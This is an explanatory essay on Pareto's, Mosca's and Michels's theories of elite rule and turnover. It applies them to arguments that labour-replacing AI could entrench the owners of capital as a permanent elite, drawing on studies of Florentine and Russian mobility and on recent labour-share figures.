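# Pareto's circulation of elites and whether AGI could freeze a permanent ruling class

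## Pareto's theory of how elites replace one another

The circulation of elites is a theory of political change that the Italian economist and sociologist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923) developed in the early twentieth century. Pareto held that a small minority governs every society, but that no such minority stays in power permanently, because new people either rise into it or overthrow it. Since late 2024, several writers have argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, would end this turnover and leave a ruling class in place permanently. Whether it could depends a good deal on why ruling groups have fallen in the past, which Pareto sought to explain.

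Pareto came to sociology late. He trained as an engineer, managed iron mines in the Arno valley, and ran for parliament as a free-trader and lost before Léon Walras chose him as his successor in the chair of political economy at Lausanne, according to Arthur Livingston's biographical note in *The Mind and Society* (1935), the four-volume English edition of Pareto's 1916 *Treatise on General Sociology*. The *Treatise* is hard to read, and the philosopher Norberto Bobbio called it "monstrous" (quoted in Adair-Toteff 2025, *Pareto on Cunning and Deceit*). Many readers know it through digests. One of the clearest is *The circulation of the élites* by the American political writer James Burnham (1943), which quotes Pareto at length. Burnham admires Pareto, and his digest should be read with that in mind.

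### Who belongs to the elite

Pareto defines the elite as the people who would get the highest marks in each branch of activity if everyone were graded from 0 to 10, as in a school examination. This group is always small, because most people score low. A leading lawyer gets 10, and a lawyer who cannot find a client gets 1. Someone who has made millions gets 10, honestly or not. A swindler who cheats many people and stays out of prison gets 8 or more, depending on the takings, while a thief who is caught after snatching a piece of silver in a restaurant gets 1. Chess players can be marked exactly from their match records.

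Hugo Drochon, a historian of political thought, stressed in the New Statesman (2017) that Pareto did not mean "elite" as praise, though people often hear it that way. Pareto's prime example was Napoleon, whose mark did not depend on whether he was a good or bad man.

Most people who score high enough to belong to the elite, such as chess champions, have no influence on politics. Pareto therefore split the elite into a governing elite, the people who directly or indirectly take a considerable part in rule, and a non-governing elite, which is everyone else in the elite. Because indirect influence counts, the governing elite can include people who hold no office. Madame de Pompadour, for example, would have scored an 8 or a 9 for her influence over Louis XV and the part she played in his reign.

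Much of the theory depends on the gap between position and ability. A place in the governing elite comes with a label, such as minister, general or rich man, and some people have the label without the ability. Pareto gives a mark of 10 to the person who made the millions, but an heir has the money and the influence that goes with it, whatever mark he would earn by his own efforts. Labels and marks would match if everyone could rise exactly as far as talent and ambition allowed, but Pareto thought that no society had ever been like that.

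### Lions and foxes

Pareto considered rulers' temperament as well as their ability. He believed that people act mostly from lasting sentiments, which he called residues, and afterwards find reasons for what they did, which he called derivations. He sorted the residues into six classes, two of which matter for his theory of elites. Class I covers the urge to combine things in new ways, experiment and scheme. Class II covers attachment to what already exists, including family, church, nation and custom.

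Rulers in whom Class I dominates are foxes, a name Pareto took from Machiavelli. They live by their wits, rely on persuasion and deceit, welcome novelty, and are usually poor at using force. In business they speculate and promote ventures. Lions, in whom Class II dominates, are ready to fight, loyal to tradition, suspicious of the new, and careful with money. In Burnham's account of Pareto, the strongest society has loyal and enduring masses and an elite that is made up largely of foxes, includes a fair number of lions, and stays reasonably open to newcomers.

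Later writers have given the lions and foxes more importance than Pareto did. Adair-Toteff, following the sociologist Clayton Fordahl, points out that they appear only three times in the whole *Treatise*, late and briefly, and that they stand for groups rather than individual leaders. He also defends Pareto against Hannah Arendt's charge that Pareto glorified violence. Pareto thought it meaningless to ask whether force in general benefits a society. Some people use force to keep the existing order and others to break it, and each side objects only to the other's force.

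### How a governing elite loses its place

Every society obstructs movement into and out of its elite. The most common obstacle is that elite parents find positions for their children, whether or not the children are able. Weak people then accumulate at the top and able people accumulate below. How open an elite is depends on practice rather than law. Burnham observed that anyone in the United States could in theory become the owner of a great industry, but he thought this had been getting harder since about the First World War. At certain periods, Athens and Rome kept hereditary rules but admitted newcomers through adoption, clientage or changes to the definition of a citizen.

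Meanwhile, the temperament of the rulers changes. A regime born in war or revolution is full of lions, because such conflicts favor people with faith, endurance and a readiness to fight. Once the regime is secure, other talents become more useful. Foxes bring prosperity and crowd out the lions. The rulers come to think they can settle everything by cleverness, and they shrink from force. Class II stays as strong as ever among the ruled.

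An elite can fall because it shuts able people out, but also because it admits only one kind of able person. In paragraph 2190 of the *Treatise*, Pareto imagines a governing class A that takes in all the most intelligent people of the subject class B. The B's can then hardly hope to outwit the A's. But people who rely on their wits are, or become, less fit for violence, so cunning collects in A and the capacity for violence in B. The B's lack only direction, which discontented members of A usually supply.

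In the same paragraph, Pareto says the process would stop if a ruling class joined intelligence to force, and "the dominion of the A's would be perpetual". He thought this would not happen, because only a few individuals have both gifts. Burnham puts the condition in terms of what rulers do, writing that a governing elite willing and able to destroy or absorb every capable malcontent has "a virtual guarantee against internal revolution". Pareto's case for the impermanence of elites is therefore empirical. It rests on the claim that cunning and the readiness to fight seldom go together in human temperament, and on the fact that rulers have had only human beings to recruit from. Anyone arguing that a ruling class could become permanent has to show that one of these has changed.

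Otherwise, the pressure leads to either gradual change or revolution. In a passage from the *Compendium of General Sociology* that The Blaze reprinted, Pareto compares the governing elite to a constantly changing river. Usually it changes slowly, as some able people enter and some weak ones drop out. When that circulation slows, unfit people accumulate in the elite and fit ones below it, until a revolution comes, like a river flooding. Slow change then resumes. In Pareto's view, the masses provide the force in a revolution, but their leaders become the new governing elite, and a good part of the old one usually survives within it. The new rulers are more like lions, and the drift towards cunning can begin again.

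Sparta, one of Pareto's examples of government by force, shows how an elite can decline when it excludes outsiders. Its citizens kept out the perioeci, who were free but had no political rights, and the helots, who worked the land as serfs. They tried to maintain their quality by killing feeble infants. Their numbers still fell, and according to Burnham their quality fell even more. In 371 BC the army of Thebes, a city that Spartans had long regarded as a second-rate ally, beat them at Leuctra, and Sparta never recovered.

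Sparta's fall fits only part of Pareto's mechanism. The Spartans were lions to the end, so a loss of nerve cannot explain their defeat. They lacked fresh recruits and foxes who could adapt to a new kind of war. A foreign army, not their subjects, brought them down. Pareto had an answer to this in an earlier essay, quoted in *Elitismo y democracia*, a Spanish study of elite theory. He argued that aristocracies have almost never perished from their enemies' attacks alone, and have caused their own ruin. On this reading, the Spartans had already weakened themselves before Thebes defeated them.

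### Persons, families and types of ruler

In his best-known line, Pareto calls history a "graveyard of aristocracies". Jacobin's *Vilfredo Pareto's Sociology of a Ruling Class in Decline* (2026) quotes it and adds that, in Pareto's view, nepotism, heredity, privileged schooling and the co-opting of outsiders had not saved them. The claim is hard to check without first defining what has to disappear for an aristocracy to count as dead.

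Individual rulers are always replaced, because they die. According to Burnham, Pareto gave this no weight, since nothing of consequence changes if another person of the same type replaces each dead ruler. Ruling families may also lose their place, leaving the rulers' grandchildren far from power. Or the type of ruler may change, with foxes taking over from lions or the other way round, and Pareto thought this was the change that shapes a society's history. Families and types can change independently. A family can hold its place for centuries by changing its type, and a revolution can bring in new families who govern much as the old ones did.

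There is now some evidence on families, and it supports Pareto less than his slogan would suggest. The longest record comes from Florence. In 1427 the city, in a fiscal crisis after long wars with Milan, surveyed the occupations and assets of about 10,000 households. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched the surnames in that survey with those in the Florentine tax records of 2011. They had no family trees, so they estimated how much the bearers of each surname earned in 1427, allowing for age and sex, and tested whether people with the higher-earning surnames still earn more. The match covered about 800 surnames and 52,000 taxpayers in the 2011 records, around a quarter of the city's Italian taxpayers.

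People whose surnames belonged to higher earners in 1427 still earn more on average today. The elasticity is about 0.04, so if a surname's bearers earned 10 per cent more in 1427, its bearers today earn about 0.4 per cent more. Descendants of families at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 have incomes 5 per cent higher on average than descendants of families at the 10th. The same comparison for real wealth gives a gap of 12 per cent. Barone and Mocetti also found dynasties in certain elite occupations, and that descendants of the top third of earners are less likely than others to end up in the bottom third, which they call a glass floor.

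An elasticity of 0.04 after six centuries, or about twenty generations, suggests that each generation passed on most of its relative advantage. If each had passed on half, about a millionth would be left after twenty generations (0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001). To leave 0.04, each would have to pass on roughly 85 per cent (0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04). This is a crude model. Barone and Mocetti give two reasons why advantage may have lasted so well. Social mobility was much lower in fifteenth-century Florence than it is now, and grandparents and earlier ancestors may have an influence beyond what parents pass on.

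Outsiders who happened to share an old Florentine surname must have moved into the city over the years, but the resulting false links should bias the estimate downward. When Barone and Mocetti reassigned the surnames at random a million times, fewer than 1 per cent of the runs gave an elasticity as high as the real one. Missing families are a bigger problem for a test of Pareto. More than half of the surnames of 1427 found no match. Some 400 of those survive in groups too small for the privacy rules on tax data, but about a third of the original names have left no trace in the modern records. Some of these families left and some died out, and a regression on surviving surnames provides little information about them. The regression also measures money, and people whose surname earns 5 per cent more than another are far from being a governing elite.

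The revolution of 1917 set out to destroy Russia's nobility, which makes Russia a test case that bears more directly on power. *Elite Circulation in Russia* (Boudoussier, 2024) draws on a survey of 1,602 people conducted by the Levada polling institute for the political scientists Tomila Lankina, Alexander Libman and Katerina Tertytchnaya. Respondents were asked which estates of the old Empire their ancestors had belonged to and whether their parents had held high managerial posts in Soviet times. Among people who reported noble ancestors, the odds of having had such a parent were 2.82 times as high. In a 2024 talk at Stanford, Lankina argued more broadly that the old hierarchy of estates outlived the revolution (outlined in Stanford CDDRL's *The Surprising Persistence of Pre-Communist Social Structures in Russia*).

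The Russian figure is less reliable than the Florentine one. In the survey, 8.3 per cent of people claimed a noble ancestor, while nobles made up 1.5 per cent of the population in the 1897 census. That is possible, as Boudoussier says, because each person has eight to sixteen ancestors in the relevant generations. But only half reported any peasant ancestors, though peasants had been 77 per cent of the population, so memory clearly favours distinguished forebears. Families that did well under the Soviets may have been better at remembering or inventing a noble great-grandmother, and that alone could produce a correlation. Another problem is that priestly ancestors raised the odds by a factor of nearly ten, far more than noble ones did, though Boudoussier had predicted they would have no effect. He suggests that education may be the common thread. If so, these families handed down schooling,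 and their former share in rule mattered little.

Boudoussier takes the noble result as support for Pareto, arguing that the foxes among the nobles foresaw the change and made themselves useful to the new regime. The result could also count against Pareto's theory, in which a revolution serves to remove people who are no longer fit to rule. Burnham's wording allows either reading, because he describes a "renewed" elite in which much of the old one survives. Robert Michels, the sociologist of party organisations, used this survival to object to Pareto that elites mix more than they replace each other. The two studies show that family advantage can outlast the fall of a regime, but neither measures whether the type of ruler changed, which mattered most to Pareto.

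### Whether the theory is circular

Pareto's theory has a problem if the nobles' survival confirms it and their disappearance would have too. Critics make this objection more generally. Pareto holds that abler people displace weaker ones, but he grades ability by success, scoring a chess player on matches won and a millionaire on money made. If the grade in politics measures power won, then whoever takes power was abler by definition, and no event could count against the theory.

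Pareto's remarks on method are of limited help. He wrote in *The Mind and Society* that definitions are "mere labels" and that one could replace the names with letters of the alphabet. This is a fair warning against arguing over words, but a prediction about A and B needs some way of telling them apart before they come into conflict.

A better reply is to drop the word "abler" and draw testable predictions from Pareto's mechanism. Governing elites that fill their places by birth should fall sooner, other things being equal, than those that admit outsiders. Rulers who have given up force should be in more danger than those who have not. The leaders of successful revolts should be defectors from the elite and talented people whom it kept out, and the regimes they establish should be readier to use force than the ones they removed. Each prediction could turn out to be false, and a historian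 can check it without deciding who deserved to win. Records usually show, for instance, whether a minister inherited his place.

This gives the theory content but doesn't make it true. Pareto and Burnham argued from chosen cases, Sparta for one fault and Athens for the opposite one, which can't show how many closed and timid elites stayed in power. Neither made the comparison that would settle the question, between closed and open elites across a large number of states.

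Pareto was convinced that ten men of courage could march on Rome at any time and put to flight the "speculators" who were enriching themselves there. He had an "utter contempt for plutocratic democracy", in Livingston's words, though he is commonly seen as an apologist for whoever holds power. When the Italian government gave way to Mussolini's March on Rome in October 1922, Pareto rose from his sickbed to announce that he had told them so. His prediction about rulers who live by cunning and flinch from force had come true, but he had given no date for it, and Livingston reports that he had already thought he saw the cataclysm coming in 1904 and again in 1914.

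The *Treatise* closes with the general law that social movements "progress in waves", with periods of rigidity and periods of free initiative following one another, according to the chapter summaries of *The Mind and Society*. Pareto wrote that every proposition in the book holds only "within the limits of time, space and experience known to us". The law therefore summarises how societies have behaved so far, and a society whose rulers no longer depended on other people would lie outside that experience.

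## Mosca and Michels on why a few rule and how they stay in power

Pareto wrote much more about the temperament of rulers than about the people who carry out their orders. Gaetano Mosca (1858–1941), a Sicilian jurist and member of parliament, paid more attention to those people. He published his first account of minority rule in 1884 and later quarrelled with Pareto over which of them had the idea first, according to Martinelli's *Gaetano Mosca's Political Theories* (2009). Robert Michels (1876–1936), a German-born sociologist who knew Mosca in Turin, asked why a few leaders end up running even organisations whose members believe in equality.

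### Why an organised minority prevails

In *Elementi di scienza politica*, his main work, Mosca (1923) held that every society beyond the most primitive has a small class that rules and a large class that obeys. He called the small class the political class, which his English translators rendered as "ruling class". Even an absolute monarch needs one to enforce his orders. He can punish one or several of its members, but he cannot destroy them all, because his orders would have no effect unless he replaced them at once.

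The ruling class prevails over the majority because it is organised. A hundred people who always act together, Mosca argued, will beat a thousand whom they face one at a time. A hundred people also find it easier to act together than a thousand do. He concluded that the larger a political community is, the smaller the proportion of its people who can rule it, and the harder it is for the rest to organise against them.

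Rulers usually have a second advantage, something their society values, such as courage in war, wealth, or religious or technical knowledge. Mosca uses Poland to show how a useful service can turn into domination. In early Polish villages everyone both farmed and fought. When the chiefs began to keep picked warriors, the villages excused these men from farm work and still gave them their share of the crop. Few people envied them, and some peasants turned down the exemption to avoid fighting. But over time the warriors grew used to fighting and the peasants to farming. The warriors demanded more until they took everything the peasants didn't need to live on, and when peasants tried to flee, the warriors bound them to the land by force.

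Mosca's claim that an organised hundred will beat an unorganised thousand doesn't settle whether the thousand could organise too. He argued that a majority can organise only by producing leaders, who then become the new ruling minority. He thought elections worked the same way, because an organised group picks the candidates before anyone votes. In 1884 he wrote that the voters do not elect their representative; he "has himself elected" by them (translation quoted in Bottomore 2006, *Elites and Society*).

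Mosca later conceded that voters have some control over policy through their representatives, and he never thought all minority rule equally good. He opposed universal suffrage as a deputy, and in 1925, as a senator, he spoke against Mussolini's bill to extend the powers of the head of government.

### The political formula

Mosca thought people want to obey a principle, not simply whoever is strongest. He called the legal and moral doctrine with which a ruling class justifies its power a political formula. Christian kings ruled as the Lord's anointed, Chinese mandarins interpreted the will of the Son of Heaven, and American officials derive their authority from the voters. Mosca considered none of these doctrines scientifically true. He remarked that nobody has ever seen the document in which God authorised certain families to govern, and that an election does not ordinarily express the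 will of the majority.

Mosca still rejected the idea that political formulas are tricks to make the masses obey. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer had called the divine right of kings the great superstition of past centuries, and the divine right of elected assemblies the great superstition of his own. Mosca replied that we should also ask whether a society can hold together without such a superstition.

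Mosca was less consistent about how freely rulers can choose their formula. In 1884 he wrote that the ruling class always adopts the one that suits it best. In the *Elementi* he added that it must rest on the beliefs and strongest feelings of the society, or at least of its politically dominant part. If so, rulers cannot simply invent a formula, and a change in beliefs can undermine their rule. A formula can also outlast the conditions that produced it. Martinelli suggests this helps explain how an elite can keep political power long after losing its real social supremacy.

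### The second stratum

Mosca divided the ruling class into two layers. At the top, a few dozen people, or perhaps a hundred, share the highest offices, and a newcomer normally needs their consent to join them. Below them is a much larger second stratum of everyone else able to direct others. Priests and warriors filled it in the earliest states, and trained officials later took over much of their work.

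Mosca believed that a state's soundness depends chiefly on this second stratum. Writing just after the First World War, he compared it to the officers who lead troops under fire. An army that lost all its generals and staff officers would suffer a severe shock, but it could promote its best regimental commanders and replace the rest within months. If it lost all the officers in direct contact with the troops, it would dissolve before anyone could replace them.

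The second stratum can also turn on the top one. Mosca observed that the surest means of imposing oneself have always been money and, above all, soldiers. In autocracies, the people who controlled the treasury and the troops in the capital often chose the next ruler, as the Praetorian Guard did in Rome and the janissaries in Constantinople. Civilians could take power more quietly. A monarch who left the work of governing to a chief minister might no longer dare to dismiss him, and in Japan great families held the emperor's real power for centuries. Mosca wrote that the subordinates of an idle aristocracy soon become the real masters, because people who do the work and know how to do it cannot fail in time to command.

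By 1923 Mosca also saw a threat from lower in society. Production had become so specialised, he thought, that a small group of workers could gravely disrupt all of society by stopping work.

It is hard to say how many people belong to this ruling class. Bottomore takes the second stratum to include practically the whole new middle class of civil servants, managers, scientists and white-collar workers. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci complained that Mosca's political class was "a puzzle", since it sometimes meant the middle class, sometimes men of property and sometimes the educated. The complaint is fair, because the more people Mosca counts as rulers, the less surprising his claim that an organised and able minority always rules.

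### How ruling classes decline

Mosca thought that every ruling class tends to become hereditary, in fact if not in law. Even where examinations are open to all, most families cannot pay for the long preparation, and many lack the connections that give a young person the right start. Some of Darwin's followers explained hereditary rule by biological superiority. Mosca pointed out that if they were right, each generation of rulers would be fitter to rule than the last, and it would be hard to explain how any ruling class ever lost power.

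Mosca explained the decline of ruling classes by changes in the society around them. He argued that a ruling class falls when it can no longer use the qualities that raised it to power, or when the service it provides stops or loses its importance. In *On the Ruling Class*, an English extract from the same work, Mosca (1939) wrote that the Roman aristocracy declined once it was no longer the only source of generals, administrators and provincial governors, and the Venetian nobility once its members stopped commanding galleys and trading overseas. A new source of wealth, a new religion or a rise in the practical value of knowledge can also bring down a ruling class, because it gives power to different people.

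Venice also shows how slowly this can happen. Its nobles kept legal control of the republic until Napoleon ended it in 1797, long after most of them had given up seafaring. Losing their function weakened them, but no rival class inside Venice removed them.

Mosca described history as a struggle between an aristocratic tendency, which keeps power in the same families, and a democratic tendency, which renews the ruling class with people from below. His use of "democratic" has little to do with voting. Imperial China was an autocracy that for long periods gave no legal privileges based on birth, while in Venice only hereditary nobles could vote.

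Neither tendency wins permanently. Rich plebeians in Rome forced their way into the highest offices, then merged with the old patricians into a new nobility that outsiders could legally join but seldom did. Mosca doubted that even abolishing private property would stop parents from passing on their position. The rulers of a collectivist state would hold both political and economic power, and he thought it would be strange if they did not use it to help their children. Even Catholic clergy, who could not legally have children, promoted their nephews.

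Like Pareto, Mosca thought that moderate renewal from below protects a ruling class, since it brings in people with the talent and the will to command. But he was more willing than Pareto to believe that a closed ruling class could last. He thought rulers hold undisputed power where beliefs, knowledge and methods of production have stayed the same for centuries, undisturbed by foreign influence. He cited India under the caste system and the late Roman Empire, where public office became hereditary by custom and then by law. Pareto expected a closed elite to decay from within. Mosca also warned against idleness, but he attributed decline mainly to change, so his theory makes it easier to imagine a ruling class lasting a very long time, provided that the society around it doesn't change.

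### Michels's iron law of oligarchy

Michels tested the idea of minority rule on an organisation that seemed unlikely to fit it, the German Social Democratic Party. It was the largest socialist party of its day and was committed to equality, and he had been a member. If a few leaders controlled even this party, it was hard to see how any large organisation could avoid being controlled in the same way. He made the argument in *Political Parties* (1911), and *Oligarchy* (1966), a selection from the English translation, sets out its steps.

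Workers are weak as individuals, so they have to organise. Their organisation soon becomes too big for direct discussion. A thousand members have trouble meeting regularly, and ten thousand could not meet often enough or hear the speaker if they did. The members therefore appoint delegates, whom they control closely at first. Italian farm workers' leagues required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, and he could not open wage negotiations without written authority signed by every member. Some early English unions chose their delegates by rotation or by lot.

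This stops working when the job becomes more difficult. A delegate who has to speak in public, negotiate and understand the law needs ability and training, so members can no longer leave the choice to chance. In 1906 the German party opened a school in Berlin for future officials. Of the 141 students in Michels's count, 52 already had jobs in the labour movement, 49 got one as soon as they finished the course, and 40 had to go back to manual work. Michels thought such schools unintentionally widened the gap between the leaders and everyone else.

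Leaders with specialised knowledge are hard to remove. Party members who spend their days at work cannot master taxation or foreign policy, and nobody can immediately replace an experienced deputy. Leaders exploit this by threatening to resign. When a critic proposed changing the rules of the General Association of German Workers in 1864, its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, said he would leave unless the members protected him from such friction, and they expelled the critic. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian chamber resigned after falling out with the party's members over the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

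Michels added that most members are glad to let someone else do the work. Between a tenth and a thirtieth of a party's voters enrolled as members, and fewer still came to meetings. He concluded, "Organization implies the tendency to oligarchy", and this became known as the iron law of oligarchy.

Michels's argument from expertise keeps most of its force, but his argument from the size of meetings is much weaker now that members can debate and vote without filling a hall. A bigger problem is that he mostly collected striking cases in which the leaders won. He also attributed part of the German workers' obedience to national character and the legacy of the Prussian drill-sergeant. If Germans were unusually obedient, a German party is weak evidence for a law about every organisation.

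The best-known exception is the International Typographical Union, the North American printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two permanent parties competed for its offices, and sitting leaders regularly lost elections and left office. The union had grown out of strong local unions that kept much of their independence, so its head office was never the only place to gain political experience. Printers were literate and earned good wages, and a defeated officer could return to the trade without losing much income or standing. Many worked at night and spent their free time with other printers in clubs and sports teams, where they could discuss union affairs without going through the leadership.

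Each of these conditions weakens a step in Michels's argument, because the members had the skills, contacts and interest that he thought ordinary members lacked. One such union is enough to refute an iron law, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that oligarchy is the usual outcome, since few organisations have members like these.

Michels's objection to Pareto, that elites mix more than they replace each other, also appears in *Political Parties*. He argued that an old elite keeps attracting and absorbing newcomers. A party's leaders can give an able critic a post, gaining his talents and removing an opponent. Pareto's account allows for this, so their views are closer than Michels implied. But Pareto thought that enough newcomers would change the character of the elite, whereas Michels expected them to be changed by joining it.

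### What rulers need from other people

The table's list of what rulers need from others is an interpretation of the three writers' texts; none of them wrote such a list. The table also applies Michels's findings about parties to rulers in general, whom those findings fit less closely.

| Need | Pareto | Mosca | Michels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | Able people from below, who might otherwise lead a revolt | Newcomers with the ability and will to command | Able critics, whom leaders absorb before they become rivals |
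| Officials | Not a central part of the theory | A large second stratum that carries out orders | Paid staff and trained experts |
| Soldiers | People ready to use force, as foxes seldom are | Officers and guards, who may also choose the ruler | None, since a party has no army |
| Belief | Loyalty to tradition among the masses | A political formula that the ruled accept | Members' conviction that they cannot manage without their leaders |

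These needs differ greatly in how much power they give other people over their rulers. A ruling group that shuts out talent may not suffer for generations, whereas one whose soldiers and officials stop obeying can fall within days. Belief matters most among soldiers and officials. A king can survive for some time if the peasants doubt his divine right, but he is in immediate danger if his guards do.

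## Whether AI would stop outsiders from rising into the elite

In the older theories, able people rise partly because rulers need them. In December 2024 Rudolf Laine, who writes about AI, published an essay arguing that AI could end this need. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reworked the essay as a chapter and added an account of why governments might stop investing in their citizens. They start from labour-replacing AI, meaning AI that does nearly all paid human work better or more cheaply, so that such work loses its market value. Their argument has five premises:

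1. Money easily buys machines but struggles to buy talent, so newcomers with little money can sometimes beat rich incumbents.
2. Labour-replacing AI removes this difficulty, because its owners can copy it and sell it to anyone who can pay for the computers.
3. People without capital therefore lose the main routes to power, which are business, science, ideas and war. Politics may stay more open.
4. States and companies that earn their money from AI lose their reason to invest in people.
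5. No great shock or deliberate policy spreads capital more evenly, so those who own it when the change comes keep their advantage and pass it on.

Laine and Drago's chapter on capital does not mention Pareto, so the comparison with him is an interpretation. In his terms, they predict that gradual entry into the elite from below will stop. *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, an essay on the website of Peter Turchin, who studies how states break down, uses vocabulary closer to that of elite theory. It argues that popular discontent brings down a regime only when breakaway "counter-elites" organise it. This claim concerns overthrow, whereas Laine and Drago are mainly concerned with whether anyone could still rise into the elite.

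### Whether money would buy talent

Laine cites the Wright brothers, who had the resources of a bicycle shop but beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. Drago and Laine attribute such upsets to the difficulty of hiring. Talent is scarce and hard to recognise in a field you don't know, and the best people often care more about their work than about pay. An AI that could do research wouldn't pose these problems. Once it had proved itself, every buyer with enough computing power could run copies of it.

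Competition among AI companies suggests that talent is still hard to buy. One reader of Laine's essay objected that Google had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had its own chips and plenty of data and cash, yet had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The reader saw no reason why AI would change this. The comparison is imperfect because Google's rivals also had rich backers, including Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. Human researchers also still matter at all these companies, so Google's position is weak evidence about a world in which they don't. The second premise would have better support if the ranking of AI companies came to follow their spending on computers.

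The second premise also assumes that whoever builds the best AI will sell it. If a developer kept its strongest system for itself, control of that system would matter more than wealth in general. Even if everyone could buy the same AI, larger fortunes would not automatically grow faster than smaller ones. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) notes that it has been unclear when small hedge funds beat large ones, but argues that AI will give large pools of capital the advantage by making it easier to extract value from information. Nobody has yet measured this predicted effect.

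### Which routes would close

AI currently makes it easier to start a company, because a small team can do more without hiring. Drago and Laine think this will reverse once AI can replace the founder too, since an investment fund could then pay for hundreds of AI-run start-ups directly. They expect human achievement in the hard sciences to end soon, because AI improves fastest where results are easy to check. Thinkers such as Keynes and Hayek were influential partly because genius is rare, and AI could produce so many ideologies that their successors go unnoticed. Few outsiders have gained great power through war since Napoleon, because a modern army needs a large industrial base.

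It is less clear whether AI would stop outsiders from rising in politics. Voters will probably want human politicians, and politicians write the rules on what AI may do. Cheap AI could help a newcomer run a campaign, but richer candidates would gain if expensive AI were much better.

This exception matters more to Pareto's theory than to Laine and Drago's, because someone elected to high office joins his governing elite without having to own capital. If business closed as a route up and politics stayed open, ambitious people would have more reason to go into politics. To prove that the governing elite would freeze, Laine and Drago would also have to show that the owners of capital would choose or control those who hold office. They come close to this when they predict that the top AI companies will have power on the level of states. But a company that powerful could still lose a fight with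 a government, and their chapter on capital does not show otherwise.

### A frozen ranking or a growing gap

AI's effect on wealth is easier to work out than its effect on politics. Suppose family A owns 100 and family B owns 1. The table shows how their wealth changes under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Years | A owns | B owns | A's wealth relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both earn 5% a year and reinvest it | 30 | 432 | 4.3 | 100 to 1 |
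| The same, but B also saves 2 a year from wages | 30 | 432 | 137 | About 3 to 1 |
| A earns 10% and B earns 8%, and both reinvest it | 50 | 11,739 | 47 | 250 to 1 |
| Both earn 8%, but A spends half of its return | 50 | 711 | 47 | 15 to 1 |

B nearly catches up in the second case because its wages are large compared with its starting wealth. Labour-replacing AI would take those wages away and return B to the first case, the frozen ranking that Laine fears, in which both families get richer and neither gains on the other.

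Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), predict something closer to the third case, a gap that keeps growing. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer. As owners accumulate more hammers, each hammer earns less, and wages rise because workers become scarce relative to tools. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

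They assume that full automation would end this. They define full automation as abundant capital and machines that can produce every good and service, or a close substitute. Extra robots would then stay useful without extra workers, and capital's share of income, historically 20 to 40 per cent in developed countries, would rise towards 100 per cent.

Trammell and Patel first consider what would happen if everyone then faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction and earned the same return. Income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person receives all the income. The United States is now at 0.42 before redistribution, and the highest level recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

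Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep growing beyond that level, because the rich would probably keep saving and earning more. Many fast-growing companies stay private, so small investors cannot buy their shares, and private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Today some of the gains from a successful new company go to its founders and early employees, which creates new fortunes. If AI did their work, investors would keep those gains. This part of the forecast is less certain than the arithmetic, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge, because AI could also help small savers pool their money and judge private companies.

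In their forecast, rich families that spend freely or invest badly would still fall behind the most patient ones, but few people from below would take their places. The wealthy elite would therefore shrink without the renewal that Pareto described.

### What the labour share can show

If AI were widely replacing workers, their share of national income should fall a long way. US pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. In *A new low for American workers*, Crosby (2026) reported that a separate Bureau of Labor Statistics measure fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series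 began in 1947. The levels of the two measures are not comparable, because the bureau's covers only part of the economy and counts some self-employment income as pay.

Most of the fall in workers' share on the bureau's measure came too early for today's AI to have caused it. Sunil (2026), in *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low*, linked the decline to automation, globalisation and weaker unions. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reported that the economist Gregory Daco said the recent productivity gains predate AI.

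The labour share could still become a useful test. Trammell and Patel point out that workers' share of income could rise, even with very productive AI, if some important work continued to need people. A fall to 20 or 10 per cent would be strong evidence that people were no longer needed, but it would not show who owned the capital, how often ownership changed hands or whether the owners governed.

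### What could still change who is on top

Catching up is also possible without wages. In the last row of the table, A spends half of its return while B reinvests all of its own, and at those rates B would draw level after about 122 years. But B can reinvest everything only if it has something else to live on, such as a basic income from the state.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), a reply to Laine. He imagined an economy in which investments grow a thousandfold in a year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. A person who invested half of it would have $25 million a year later, far more than a neighbour who spent everything. A billionaire would have a trillion dollars by then, still 40,000 times as much as the saver. Saving a basic income would therefore create new inequality among people who started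 with little, and hardly affect those at the top.

Large families could narrow the gap more. If A's descendants had four children each and B's had two, the gap between their heirs would halve in every generation, and a lead of 100 to 1 would disappear in seven. Alexander raised this possibility but doubted it would matter much, because some of the rich would keep their fortunes together. Trammell and Patel expect heirs to have less freedom to squander money, since family trusts can already restrict spending and AI trustees might enforce the restrictions more reliably.

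A stronger objection is that the most valuable kind of capital could change. When labour is no longer scarce, the largest profits should go to whoever owns whatever is scarce next, perhaps chip factories, electricity or rare minerals. Because those are also capital, this change would not restore the value of work, but it would threaten people who own the wrong kind, as Mosca would have expected of a new source of wealth. Trammell and Patel note that developers of past technologies seldom kept most of the profits. For example, people who traded goods carried by rail gained more than the railways' owners.

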